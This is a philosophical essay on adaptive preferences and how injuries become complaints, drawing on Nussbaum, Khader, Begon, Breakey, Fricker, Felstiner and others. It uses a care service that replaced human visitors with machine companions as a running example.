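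This proposal gives a mixed result for the second client of the care service. She has spent ten years with her machine companion, so her liking for it may have come from attention, as Holt's love of parenthood did. But she can't have lost interest in visitors by attending to them, because she had none. Her preference for the companion over visitors depends on both attitudes, and only the first could have the kind of history that Pettigrew approves of. If the companion's makers designed it to win her over, it is also doubtful that she was left to make up her own mind even about the companion.

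### Endorsement and the regress

The client might reply that she has thought it over and is happy with what she wants. That would settle the matter on an influential view that began with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, which holds that a desire is someone's own if it fits her higher-order desires about what to want. But her higher-order desires may have adapted too. Pettigrew describes a gay man in a deeply religious community who comes to prefer relationships with women because the community rules out relationships with men. The community also limits what sort of person he can be, so he comes to prefer being someone who prefers relationships with women, and his still higher-order desires adapt in the same way. His desires then all fit together, which Enoch would take as a sign of how deep the oppression goes.

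A person who reflects on her desires can even favour the adapted one over the healthy one. In Friedman's example, an oppressed wife wants to have only obedient desires, so she would reject her own reluctance to wash the dishes. Colburn points out that her wish to be obedient may itself be a reaction to how few options a chauvinistic society gives an independent-minded woman.

A natural response is that the standards people use in reflection must also be their own, but this leads to a regress. Suppose the client approves of her preference because she thinks sensible old women don't make demands. If endorsement is what makes an attitude hers, she must also endorse this standard, perhaps because she thinks it dignified to be sensible, and then she must endorse her idea of dignity. If the series never ends, no preference qualifies. If it ends with a standard she has not endorsed, it is unclear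 why that standard could do without endorsement when her original preference could not. If it goes in a circle, her standards support one another, as they would in someone who had adapted completely. Enoch faces a version of this problem because he makes an exception for people who make a preference their own. He says in a footnote that their motives for doing so must probably also be free of an autonomy deficit.

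The best reply is that we can treat a standard as a person's own unless we have a specific reason to doubt it, such as evidence that the same deprivation produced it. Colburn's independence condition and Enoch's criterion can both work this way, since they require that something be absent from a standard's history and don't require another endorsement. Suppose the client learned as a girl, while nursing her grandmother, that nobody should be left alone just because she is old. The service withdrew her visits long afterward, so losing them can't have produced this standard. If she judges her present life by it and still finds it good, her endorsement carries some weight.

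This ends the regress for people who have standards from before or outside the deprivation. It is less helpful in the case of the woman who goes hungry, because all her standards may have formed under it. Some philosophers, including John Christman and Suzy Killmister, whom Enoch names, accept that such a person can be autonomous. Enoch suggests that Christman is largely worried about what the state might do to people whose choices it calls non-autonomous. If so, Christman and Enoch may disagree less about the woman than about how the word "autonomy" should be used.

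### What "I have no complaint" can do

Suppose the second client signs a review form that says "I have no complaint". She may be releasing the service from a duty, as a creditor does when she forgives a debt, and this would change what the service owes her. Or she may only be reporting that, as far as she can tell, nobody has wronged her, which is at most evidence of what the service owes her. The managers would be wrong to treat such a report as a release.

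Even a fully autonomous release may cover less than those relying on it hope. Enoch observes that consent is often contrastive, in that a person consents to one thing rather than another. He discusses a woman in a polygamous Mormon community who becomes a man's third wife because her only alternative is to remain unmarried. She consents to marrying rather than staying single, but not to having only those two options. Similarly, a client who accepted a machine companion rather than an empty room did not thereby agree that the service could stop sending visitors.

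Colburn writes about autonomy rather than waivers, but his view suggests that a client cannot yet waive her claim against a service if a covert influence explains her preference, because she has not decided the matter for herself. She could waive it later, if she learned how her preference was formed and said the same thing for her own reasons. If endorsement on reflection were enough for autonomy, she could waive it now, just by saying so after thinking it over.

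On Enoch's view, her waiver has less force than usual, and perhaps none, if the wrong she is waiving helped make her willing to waive it. He thinks this is probably true whoever did the wrong, so a charity that took over the service's contract could not rely on her signature either. For Pettigrew, the waiver's force depends on how she lost interest in visitors. Even if her consent is not fully effective, it may still have some force, as he suggests the offer of the ornament does.

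None of this entitles the service to force a visit on her. Enoch insists that an autonomy deficit is not in itself a reason to interfere. It removes one objection to interfering, but others remain, including her sovereignty, the harm that clumsy interventions do, and the difficulty of knowing what caused a preference. The service can respect her refusal of a visit today and still have a duty to offer another next month, and her refusal doesn't excuse its failure to offer any for ten years.

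A client's statement that she has no complaint may still be evidence that the service has not wronged her, but it is weaker evidence if clients adapt. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50 per cent chance that the service has wronged its clients, and that 95 per cent of clients would say they had no complaint if it had not. If clients did not adapt, perhaps only 30 per cent would say this when wronged. One client's statement would then raise the probability that the service had not wronged her from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76 per cent. If clients adapted so thoroughly that 90 per cent would say they had no complaint even when wronged, the probability would rise only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent. Asking more clients would not help much if they had all adapted to the same change, since their answers would have a common cause.

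## Objections to what an adapted preference is for, and the sceptics' replies

Some philosophers judge contentment by what a person lacks rather than by how she came to be content, so they don't need to reconstruct her history. Suppose nobody knows how the care service's second client came to prefer a machine companion. A newcomer could still see that weeks go by without another person entering her flat. But these philosophers need a standard for deciding which kinds of lack matter, and they have to be willing to apply it to people who say they are fine.

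### Satisfaction as a faulty gauge

Amartya Sen's version of this approach starts from a problem of measurement. A government that wants to help the worst off could compare people by asking how satisfied they are. But Sen argues, in a passage that LibreTexts quotes, that what seems feasible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Suppose, with invented figures, that people in one village have lived on 1,500 calories a day for a generation, while people in another ate 2,500 until last winter and now eat 2,000. Asked to rate their diet out of ten, people in the first village give it 7 and people in the second give it 4. A planner who goes by the ratings will send grain to the second village, even though everyone answered honestly.

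Before the planner could correct the ratings for adaptation, she would have to find out by some other means how badly off people in each village were, and then she would hardly need the ratings. Sen's own example is a survey in Bengal in which widows were in worse health than widowers but reported less ill health.

Sen would have the planner look at capabilities instead. A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as eating well or having company, and a functioning is the doing or being itself. Two clients may both spend the afternoon alone and be happy, but the one who likes her solitude and could have a visitor any day has the capability for company, while the one whom nobody will visit lacks it.

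Adaptation can distort capability measures too, as Robeyns points out in the LibreTexts chapter. If researchers ask a community which capabilities matter, people who have learned to expect little may leave out those they assume they can never have. A woman who has an opportunity may also think, wrongly, that it is closed to her or that she ought not to take it. An observer who respects her choices will then record that she freely turned it down.

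### Nussbaum's list

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Martha Nussbaum (2001) defends a list of central human capabilities as a basis for political principles. The list includes nourishment, bodily health, bodily integrity, practical reason and emotional attachments. She holds that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy, and she does not let such preferences decide which capabilities matter. She acknowledges that the list goes against what many people have wanted for women and, more controversially, what many women seem to have wanted for themselves. One of her examples is Vasanti, who stayed for years in an abusive marriage before leaving. Nussbaum reports that Vasanti now has very firm views about the importance of her bodily integrity.

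Nussbaum judges an adapted preference by what it is for, whereas Elster finds it suspect if the person adjusted it without noticing. *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (Begon, 2015) discusses Nussbaum's example of adults who have given up childhood dreams of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player, which she thinks is often a good thing. Nussbaum also considers educational videos that SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, made to show women more of their options. She thinks we wouldn't call it progress if the videos had taught women to hide at home all day or to believe that they were made for physical abuse, and that we approve of the real videos only because we already believe that self-respect and economic agency are good. So a woman's preference formed by habit counts if it is for an item on Nussbaum's list of central capabilities, but not if it is against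 one.

If "emotional attachments" on Nussbaum's list includes human company, she can say that something is wrong in the second client's life without knowing how her preference formed. But the client can't challenge the list by pointing to her own life, because being satisfied without an item on it makes her preference unreliable. Begon sees a possible vicious circle here. Nussbaum hopes that people with reliable preferences will converge on the list, but she treats their preferences as reliable only if they value what is on it. She could reply that the list rests on an independent moral argument and that desires only add support, which seems to be her view. This breaks the circle, but then consulting people adds little to the case for the list.

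Nussbaum tries to limit the paternalism by making capability the political goal and leaving people to decide whether to use it. A government that followed her would make sure Vasanti had somewhere safe to go, and Vasanti would decide whether to go there. Nussbaum admits that this only partly avoids the problem, because her idea of choice involves a kind of critical reasoning that many people do not practise.

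### Khader's definition

The philosopher Serene Khader also judges preferences by a standard of flourishing, but a more modest one. Under her 2011 definition, which LibreTexts reproduces, a preference is adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for her basic flourishing, and we do not think she would have formed it in good conditions. Khader limits the standard to basic flourishing, and lets it stay vague, because people in different cultures agree more about the basics than about the good life as a whole.

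The definition excludes many preferences that might otherwise cause concern. Giving up on opera does not threaten anyone's basic flourishing. A rich banker who ruins his health through overwork did not form his ambition in deprived conditions. A nun who fasts severely in a poor country may be devout enough that she would have done the same in a rich one. But it does seem to cover the woman in Enoch's example, who contentedly goes hungry so that her husband and sons can eat more than they need. Hunger is incompatible with basic flourishing, she grew up in a society that violates her rights, and it is hard to believe she would have acquired this preference if everyone around her had treated her as an equal.

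Unlike Nussbaum's list, the last condition commits the critic to a claim about how people would behave. If women in similar families ate no better after years of equal treatment and secure food, the critic would have to consider whether he had misunderstood them. But the condition concerns what a person would have come to want, and improving her situation now may not show that, because her wants may stay adapted even after the option returns.

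The condition about basic flourishing also requires a moral judgment, so the care service's managers could misapply it, just as they could misapply Enoch's test. If they think an old woman needs only comfort and entertainment, they will find her preference for a machine consistent with her flourishing.

Khader warns investigators about three mistakes, which she calls occupational hazards. An investigator may treat a practical obstacle as a state of mind, for instance by blaming low aspirations when a woman misses appointments at a clinic that is a day's walk away. He may misunderstand a trade-off and conclude that a mother who skips meals to pay school fees doesn't care about her health. Or he may fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of flourishing and pity a woman for never wanting a home of her own when she loves living with fifteen relatives. Khader therefore wants anyone who suspects adaptation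 to first talk with the people concerned about how the preference affects their lives, and then look for a remedy with them.

### People who know what they are giving up

The case of the mother who skips meals illustrates an objection critics make to much of the writing on adaptive preferences. The philosopher Uma Narayan, for example, objects to treating women in patriarchal societies as dupes when many of them are bargaining under constraint. They give up something they want for something they want more, and they know what they are losing.

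Begon applies a point from Khader to the Bengal widows. A widow might prefer to go hungry because she cares more about her children's health than her own, or because well-fed children can look after her when she is old. Given how few options she has, this may be a sensible decision. An economist who attributes her choice to faulty reasoning insults her and overlooks the food shortage that explains it.

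In *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, Baber (2017) replies to Khader, who argues that a theory of preference satisfaction would oblige us to fulfil wants that bad circumstances have deformed. Baber thinks this criticism relies on a questionable understanding of preference. If a preference is a comparison, the fact that the widow prefers going hungry to seeing her children starve doesn't mean she prefers it to everyone having enough. A utilitarian who gave her a spare sack of rice would satisfy a preference she already has, without needing to decide that any of her wants were deformed.

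Vasanti, Nussbaum's leading example, may not have changed her preferences at all. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that in Nussbaum's description Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. She hated it and had stopped expecting anything else. Breakey calls this resignation and distinguishes two ways it comes about. In learned helplessness, people find that nothing they do improves their situation, and they stop acting on their preferences. In learned worthlessness, others convince them that their happiness gives no one a reason to act.

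Someone who is bargaining or resigned still knows of something they could complain about. The widow may tell an interviewer that she accepts her diet, but if he asks what she would do with another sack of rice, he will learn that she is hungry. Vasanti could have told him that the abuse was bad, although he might have had to persuade her that this mattered. A person who has truly adapted would give a contented answer to either question.

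Enoch's hungry woman is supposed to be such a person, and unlike the widow's hunger, hers doesn't save anyone. Critics may reasonably doubt that many real women are like this, but the objection from agency doesn't show that none are. It also doesn't follow that a bargain is fair because someone chose to make it, since a man who hands his wallet to an armed robber has also made the best trade open to him.

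### Difference and deprivation

Outsiders often mistake disabled people's unfamiliar ways of flourishing for deprivation. Barnes (2009), in *Disability and adaptive preference*, makes this a general objection to the capability approach. As Begon sets out Barnes's reasoning, the approach treats a physical disability as the absence of some basic good, such as bodily integrity or physical health, so a disabled life must be worse than an otherwise similar life without the disability. Nussbaum counts a preference for something worse as adaptive when it responds to a lack of better options. So when a deaf woman says that her life is going well and that she doesn't want it to be different, a capability theorist will dismiss what she says.

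The theorist discounts a deaf woman's statement that she is content, but would have taken her seriously if she had said that deafness made her miserable. So nothing she could say would count against the assumption that deafness is bad for her, and this is a poor way to treat the person who knows most about it. Disabled people also have practical reasons to worry about this reasoning, since doctors and officials sometimes have to judge the quality of their lives.

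Begon thinks Barnes is uncharitable to Nussbaum, who insists that disabled people can and should have the whole range of central capabilities. The usual accounts of adaptive preferences are based on either autonomy or well-being. In *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality of a Life with Disability*, Stramondo (2021) argues that neither account supports a blanket claim that adaptation has distorted disabled people's judgments of their own lives. If he is right, the dismissal Barnes describes misuses the idea, but people who already think of disability as a tragedy can easily make that mistake.

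A critic of oppression still needs a way to distinguish the deaf woman's contentment from the hungry woman's, since both lack something most people value. Barnes would ask whether the preference is shaped by an intrinsic feature of the person or by something extrinsic. She counts sex, sexuality and disability as intrinsic, and thinks a person's preference for being as she is deserves trust even if being that way makes her life harder. Social wrongs are extrinsic, so we may distrust an abused wife's preference for her marriage. In a companion paper, Barnes adds that her view of disabled people as a legitimate minority does not make it permissible to cause disability or withhold medical treatment for it.

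Begon objects that this line is in the wrong place. An intrinsic condition such as chronic pain can deprive someone of a central capability without anyone having wronged her. Much of what makes deafness disabling is extrinsic, such as schools that spend so long teaching deaf children to lip-read and speak that they neglect the rest of their education. Begon would ask whether the person has had the opportunity she now says is unimportant. A deaf woman has never heard music, but Begon does not think a dignified life requires all five senses. Barnes herself quotes Helen Keller's description of a world "built of touch-sensations" that is full of life. If the deaf woman can communicate, learn, work and take part in politics, she has the central capabilities and speaks about them from experience. But if employers have always refused to hire her and she concludes that meaningful work is not essential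 to a good life, Begon would not take her conclusion as evidence about what people are entitled to.

The demands people still make can help to separate the two cases. Begon cites the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who observes that deaf people do not demand compensation for being unable to hear. They insist that sign language is as valuable as speech. But many object to stigma and exclusion. Elster suggested that someone who wants many things she can't have probably doesn't habitually adapt her preferences to what she can get. By that reasoning, these objections make deaf people more credible when they say that deafness itself is no misfortune. The hungry woman objects to nothing about her situation, so we have no comparable reason to trust her.

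None of this shows that every disability is harmless. Gould (2022) argues in *Why Intellectual Disability is Not Mere Difference* that Barnes's view does not extend to intellectual disability, which he thinks makes a person worse off even when others fully accommodate it. A high score on a life-satisfaction survey would not refute him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* explains, philosophers typically use "well-being" to mean how well someone's life is going, not a psychological state. The score is still evidence, though, and Barnes objects to dismissing it unexamined.

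### In defence of adapting

Some philosophers deny that adapting is a fault. Donald Bruckner published a defence of adaptive preferences in 2009. Breakey quotes its central test, that an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it after examining it. Bruckner asks whether she could keep the preference autonomously, even if she did not acquire it autonomously. Breakey gives the example of Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to make a fortune from her. She is now free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, however badly her parents behaved.

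Enoch's hungry woman may also pass this test, since she would probably approve of eating less on reflection. Much depends on how well informed that reflection has to be, because she might change her mind if she learned what years of malnutrition do to the heart and bones. If she wouldn't change her mind, then under Bruckner's test her preference is rational and she has a reason to act on it. But passing the test doesn't settle whether her husband owes her more food, just as Amy's love of tennis doesn't excuse her parents.

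Breakey goes further and argues that adapting can be wise. He draws on the Stoics and Epicureans, the main Hellenistic schools, who thought happiness depends heavily on having desires one can fulfil. Someone who wants what she can't get will be disappointed, and may suffer fear and stress long before that. Epicurus thought unfulfilled desire could itself be painful. Hopeless desires also compete for time and effort with desires she could satisfy. Breakey therefore defends what he calls Hellenistic adaptation, in which a person loses a desire because holding on to it was making her unhappy. She may do this deliberately, for example by burning an old lover's photographs, or without intending to, as when she gradually gets over him.

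Breakey thinks adapting a preference can also increase autonomy. The Stoic Epictetus warned that anyone who can give or withhold what you want is your master. By this reasoning, a client who stops longing for visits no longer depends on the managers for her happiness. Berlin's ruler, who conditions his subjects out of inconvenient desires, could misuse the argument. But Breakey is describing how a person can gain some control over a situation she didn't choose, which doesn't justify putting her in it.

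Breakey distinguishes Hellenistic adaptation, in which a person decides she would do better not to want something, from sour grapes, in which she goes on to conclude that it isn't worth wanting. Breakey thinks a woman in illiberal conditions can rationally, and in some important senses autonomously, decide she would rather not have a job. But her own adjustment cannot support the conclusion that paid work is wrong for all women, including her daughters, whatever their circumstances.

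Whether Breakey would defend the hungry woman therefore depends on why she is content. If she used to long for more food and lost the desire because it only made her miserable, he would respect the preference as hers. If she is content because she believes women's hunger doesn't matter, he would say she has learned a false moral belief. A reformer could then challenge that belief without telling her that she doesn't know what she wants.

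Breakey also suggests, less convincingly, that the limits of adaptation could help us draw up a list of human needs. People seem unable to adapt to widespread powerlessness and become helpless instead, which hints that everyone needs some control over their life. But people can become content with things that go on harming them. The hungry woman may have adapted completely in her mind but not in her body. And if the second client became content without human company, someone using this method might conclude that she had never needed company.

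### Does adaptation explain anything?

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no stand on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it cannot be because they are adaptive. To see the appeal of this claim, suppose the hungry woman has a cousin who grew up with plenty of food and equal treatment, and who eats just as little because she has always liked feeling empty. Both are malnourished. If this is bad for one, it is presumably bad for the other, but only the hungry woman has adapted. An adult who no longer dreams of singing opera has also adapted, and nothing seems to be wrong. It seems we could explain everything wrong in the hungry woman's case by describing her health, her beliefs and how others treat her.

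*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) tries to meet this challenge by identifying an error specific to some adaptive preferences, in which a person changes the meaning of the reasons behind her preference. For example, a client may always have said that she likes an afternoon with company. She still says it, but "company" used to mean a person who had come to see her, and now it includes a machine that chats. She may not notice that the meaning has changed. This would be a mistake, but it would explain only some cases. The hungry woman might still mean the same thing by "enough to eat" and simply not want it.

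Even if Dorsey is right that adaptation is not what makes a situation bad, it could still matter because it weakens contentment as evidence that the situation is good. How much this matters depends on what other evidence there is. A doctor can weigh the hungry woman and test her blood, so an investigator who follows Dorsey and ignores adaptation will still find out that she is malnourished. No such test can show whether an old woman is owed company, so people who disagree about that will naturally rely more on whether she says she misses it.

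### Speaking for oneself and for others

Bruckner and Breakey give good reasons to let a contented person run her own life, but they don't show that her contentment settles what others owe her. Breakey himself thinks an adaptive preference gives a person a genuine reason to accept or refuse what happens to her, but is a poor reason for allocating resources or opportunities to other people, who may not share the circumstances she adjusted to. The hungry woman may refuse a second helping for herself, but that is no reason to give her daughter less.

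Begon makes a similar division without relying on the claim that the person is irrational. She calls a preference "well-being adaptive" if the person formed it irrationally and it is a poor guide to that person's interests, and "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. A preference can be either, both or neither.

| Preference | Poor guide to one's own interests? | Poor guide to entitlements? |
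|---|---|---|
| A kidnap victim wants to stay with her captor | Yes | Yes |
| A fox decides he doesn't want grapes he can't reach | Yes | No, because he had no claim to them |
| A widow goes hungry so that her children can eat | No, given her options | Yes |
| A well-informed person wants enough to eat | No | No |

The widow's case answers much of the objection from agency, because we can deny that her acceptance of hunger lowers her claim to food without calling her a dupe. Barnes's objection also has less force against this distinction than against Nussbaum's, because someone who has the central capabilities can reject one of them and still have her view counted. Dorsey could accept the distinction too, since the widow's claim depends on her need for food, whether or not she has adapted.

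Begon's test is harder to apply to the care service. She says that we may call a preference justice adaptive if the person formed it in the absence of a central capability. She also says that we should exclude someone's view only if she has never experienced the opportunity she rejects. These rules usually give the same result, but they conflict for the second client, who had visitors for years and lost interest only after they stopped coming. Under the second rule, we would count her view that company is unimportant because she has experienced it, but under the first we would exclude that view because she formed it when company was no longer available. The first rule seems better here. Her experience of visitors gave her the information she needed to judge their importance, but ten years without any could still distort her judgment.

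Begon also lets the list of central capabilities change over time. The list depends on what people can reasonably expect, given their technology and social conditions, so a sixteenth-century villager was not entitled to twentieth-century health care and her contentment without it was not justice adaptive. This makes sense for medicine that nobody had invented, but if everyone came to agree with the AI system that old people have no claim on human company, expectations would fall, and company might drop off the list. Begon could reply that people could still reasonably expect visits, since as many people would be able to make them as before. But to use that reply, someone would have to notice that expectations had fallen further than circumstances required, when hardly anyone still expected a visit.

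## The steps from a wrong to a complaint, and what stops each

Even if the care service owes its clients human company, nobody will complain that it is missing until a client has taken several steps. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1981), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, divide them into three. The first is naming, in which a person recognises that something has injured her. The second is blaming, in which she holds someone else at fault. The third is claiming, in which she tells whoever she thinks is responsible and asks for a remedy. If the other side refuses any part of the claim, or delays so long that she takes the delay as a refusal, they have a dispute.

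One of their examples is shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation. For a long time these men took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and grounds for compensation, only when they began to see their breathlessness as a problem. A worker who saw it that way had named his injury. He moved on to blaming when he held his employer or the manufacturer responsible, and to claiming when he asked one of them to pay.

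Blaming takes more than unhappiness. The injured person must feel wronged and think that something could be done about it, however unlikely that is in practice. Someone who grumbles about the weather or wishes he were better looking has no grievance in this sense. A client who says the evenings are long has named a discomfort but is not yet making a moral complaint.

Felstiner and his co-authors think most injuries drop out before anyone outside the injured person's circle hears of them. They therefore suspect that some well-meant reforms increase inequality. Lower court fees and small claims courts help people who already know that someone has wronged them, and these people tend to have other advantages. A free complaints line at the care service would have the same limitation.

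### How many grievances become claims

A companion survey by Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, measured what happens after blaming. In January 1980, interviewers telephoned about 1,000 households in each of five US federal judicial districts. They asked about 33 kinds of problem over the previous three years, mostly leaving out those worth less than $1,000. Of the 5,147 households, 41.6 per cent reported at least one grievance. Of the grievances that had ended by the interview, 71.8 per cent had led to a claim.

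| For every 1,000 grievances | All types | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 718 | 294 |
| Disputes | 449 | 216 |
| Disputes in which someone used a lawyer | 103 | 29 |
| Court filings | 50 | 8 |

Discrimination grievances led to claims far less often than grievances about the other main types of problem, for which the rate was between 80 and 95 per cent. Miller and Sarat suggest several reasons. Someone who needs a job may do better to keep looking than to fight for a place with an employer who didn't want her. She may blame herself or be unsure what the law covers, and even if she wins, people may call her a troublemaker. The rate for discrimination varies by place. *To Confront or Not to Confront* describes a replication in the Australian state of Victoria in which 49 per cent of discrimination grievances led to claims.

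Miller and Sarat conclude that Americans readily seek redress when the stakes are substantial. That may be true of people who think someone has wronged them, but the survey started with grievances its respondents already recognised. As *Disputing in Legal and Nonlegal Contexts* points out, many injuries go unperceived and so cannot appear in such data. In an invented example, 1,000 people suffer a wrong, 500 of them notice it, 300 blame someone and 216 make a claim. A survey that starts from grievances would put the rate of complaint at 72 per cent, although only 21.6 per cent of those wronged complained.

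One of the survey's results is especially relevant to the care service. Other things being equal, the chance that a household reported any grievance fell by about 0.7 percentage points with each additional year of the household head's age. Miller and Sarat suggested that older people may be wiser in their dealings and so get into less trouble. Older people may also be less likely to see a problem as a grievance, and the survey could not distinguish between these explanations.

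### Naming: the loss that doesn't register

The simplest obstacle to naming is ignorance. Felstiner and his colleagues imagine people who live downwind of a nuclear test site, some of whom have cancer without knowing it. Those responsible for the radiation may have helped keep them ignorant. The sick could find out from a blood test or an honest official.

Adapted expectations are harder to correct, because the person may have all the facts. The care service's second client knows that nobody visits her, but she no longer expects visitors, so a week alone doesn't feel like a loss. On a smaller scale, expectations can also affect how people feel about their purchases. Felstiner and colleagues suggest that better-off consumers are more dissatisfied with what they buy because they expect more, even though the goods are no worse.

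The three-step model does not quite fit someone who has adapted completely. In the model, an injurious experience is one that the person who has it disvalues, so a client who no longer minds being alone has suffered no injury and has nothing to name. The paper that introduced the model acknowledges that a researcher who wants to count unnoticed injuries must use somebody's idea of what an injury is, and that if he imposes his own he may miss some of what his subjects suffer. This hardly matters with cancer, which almost everyone disvalues. But people disagree about whether a friendly machine is a poor substitute for a visitor, so anyone counting the clients' unnoticed injuries must first decide what the service owes them.

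A person can also feel that something is wrong but lack the concept to say what it is. Carmita Wood worked in a physics department at Cornell University in the 1970s and left her job because of a professor's persistent sexual advances. When a claims investigator asked why she had left after eight years, she was at a loss to describe what had happened, according to Susan Brownmiller's history of the women's movement, quoted in BroadAgenda. The term "sexual harassment" did not yet exist. Wood later met a group of women who compared their experiences, and they came up with the term while planning a public meeting.

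The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses this case to explain what she calls hermeneutical injustice. In *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, Fricker (2016) describes a pool of concepts that almost anyone in a society can use and expect others to understand. Groups with little power contribute less than their fair share to it, so their members are more likely to have experiences that they urgently need to explain, for example to an employer or a jury, but cannot explain in the shared terms. The injustice is this unfair disadvantage, which comes on top of whatever else has happened to them.

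Some people fully understand their own experience but cannot get it across to others. Fricker's example is Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, who knows that a religious fanatic is stalking him but finds that the police have no box for it on their form. *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* (Goetze, 2018) discusses groups that have developed their own ways of describing what happens to them, which outsiders do not share. The care service could create Joe's problem with a review form that only has boxes for food, medicine and faulty equipment. If a client writes "lonely" in the margin, the managers may record a fault in her companion and send her a newer one.

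Unlike someone who has adapted, Wood was upset, intimidated and confused. A wellbeing survey might have shown that she was unhappy, but not why. It would have shown nothing wrong with the second client, who could easily describe being alone but doesn't want to.

### Blaming: misfortune, fairness and comparison

Felstiner and colleagues note that people who blame themselves for an injury are less likely to voice a grievance about it, or even to see it as an injury. In Brownmiller's history, Wendy Sanford joined a women's discussion group in the late 1960s. She and her husband had both blamed her for what people now call postnatal depression. After hearing other women's stories for 45 minutes, she put it down to physiology and isolation. Similarly, a client who thinks her visitors stopped coming because she had become dull company has no reason to think otherwise until she hears that everyone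 else lost their visitors in the same month.

Other people also affect what she thinks she is entitled to. Relative deprivation is the sense of having less than you are entitled to, and it depends on whom you compare yourself with. In *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966), the sociologist W. G. Runciman argued that a person is relatively deprived of something if she lacks it, sees that others have it (or that she once had it or expected to), wants it, and thinks she could feasibly have it.

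The change at the care service weakens three of these conditions. Every client lost her visits, so none has a neighbour who still gets them, and each can compare her present life only with her own past. A client who adapts no longer wants visits. Clients also have little reason to think visits are feasible once the managers have said there is no money. If the service had withdrawn visits from only every second client, it would have done less harm but probably received more complaints.

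Comparing their experience with someone else's can also lead people to blame the wrongdoer instead of feeling ashamed. Felstiner and colleagues describe a Chicago television programme in which a woman said that police had strip-searched her during a routine traffic stop and that she had won damages. Hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. They presumably knew already that the searches had been unpleasant, but now they had evidence that the police were at fault and that someone like them could do something about it.

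System justification theory offers another reason why people who know they are badly off may not blame anyone. John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed in 1994 that people are motivated to see existing social arrangements as fair and legitimate, as well as to think well of themselves and their groups. It is unsettling to believe that one depends on an unfair arrangement and cannot change it, and believing that the arrangement is fair relieves some of that discomfort.

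Sour grapes and system justification can therefore occur separately. A client with sour grapes stops valuing visits, but one who justifies the system may value them as much as ever and cry when the evenings draw in. She is unhappy but has no grievance, because she insists that the managers did their best with the money they had. The strongest form of system justification theory implies that the people an arrangement harms most will sometimes defend it most, because they have the most discomfort to relieve, though psychologists dispute this. Arrangements are also sometimes fair, and the client who excuses the managers could be right about the money.

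### Claiming: leaving, staying quiet and not being heard

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Customers or members can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Economists had tended to see exit as healthier, since losing customers gives a firm a reason to improve. Hirschman observed that exit can also remove the people who would have complained most. He thought this had happened to the Nigerian railways, which remained inefficient after road haulage gave their most demanding customers an alternative.

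The care service could lose its critics in the same way. The families who care most about company, and can afford it, hire private visitors and cancel the contract. The managers learn that they have lost some clients but not necessarily why, and satisfaction among those who remain goes up. Clients who can't afford to leave can only complain, and the organisation they would complain about also brings their medicines. Hirschman thought loyalty could keep people from leaving and encourage them to speak up, particularly if they could still threaten to leave, which these clients can't.

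*Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), by the economist Timur Kuran, explains how preference falsification, like that of the tenant who feared eviction, can keep an unpopular arrangement in place. Whether a person objects in public depends partly on how many others already do, because objecting becomes less risky as their number grows. An arrangement that nearly everyone privately dislikes can therefore look popular for years and then collapse suddenly.

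A small change in one person's courage may decide whether a group protests or stays silent. In a hypothetical block of ten cold flats, all ten tenants want the heating repaired. The first will complain whatever the others do, the second will complain once one other tenant has, the third once two others have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. Each complaint prompts the next, and the landlord soon has ten. If the first tenant were slightly more timid and would complain only after somebody else had, nobody would go first and the landlord would receive no complaints. All ten would still want the heating repaired, and the other nine would have the same courage as before.

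Kuran also thought that public silence gradually changes private opinion, because people form many of their views from what they hear others say. If nobody objects aloud, the next generation may never consider the arguments for objecting. Pettigrew describes how one frightened person may come to prefer what keeps her safe. In Kuran's account, her children may acquire the same preferences without being frightened, because they have grown up hearing nothing else. Silence that began as an obstacle to claiming can then keep the next generation from naming the wrong.

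Those who do speak may not be believed. Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when a listener's prejudice lowers the credibility he gives a speaker. A care worker who assumes that old people are muddled, for example, may treat a client's complaint as a symptom of confusion. Fricker adds that a group whose members regularly suffer this will contribute less to the shared pool of concepts. Its members' later complaints will then be harder to put into words.

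A sympathetic listener can also talk someone out of a complaint. Felstiner and colleagues report Stewart Macaulay's research on how lawyers deal with dissatisfied consumers, which found that the lawyer typically persuades the client that the grievance is not serious, that nothing can remedy it, or that it isn't worth pursuing. A client who accepts the first of these gives up the grievance as well as the claim.

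### Mill and Lukes on power over what people want

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill considers an early version of the argument from contentment, which holds that men's rule over women differs from other kinds of domination because women accept it voluntarily. He replies that many women do not accept it, and points to those who had petitioned Parliament for the vote. He also thinks that many more would complain if they had not been brought up to think complaining improper for a woman.

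Mill then explains why the others seem willing. Most masters, he says, keep their slaves obedient through fear. But men want women's affection as well as their obedience, so they have used education to make women willing slaves. Girls learn from their earliest years that a good woman submits and lives for others. A wife also depends on her husband for her income, pleasures and social position, so girls can be expected to make being attractive to men the main aim of their lives.

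On the later steps, Mill observes that people under a long-established power begin by complaining only of its abuse, never of the power itself. A wife complains that her husband is cruel, but it doesn't occur to her to complain about the law that puts her in his power. She has named an injury and blamed her husband for it, but she hasn't blamed the institution of marriage. She also has good reason to keep even this complaint to herself, because, Mill thinks, nothing provokes a violent husband more than a complaint about his violence.

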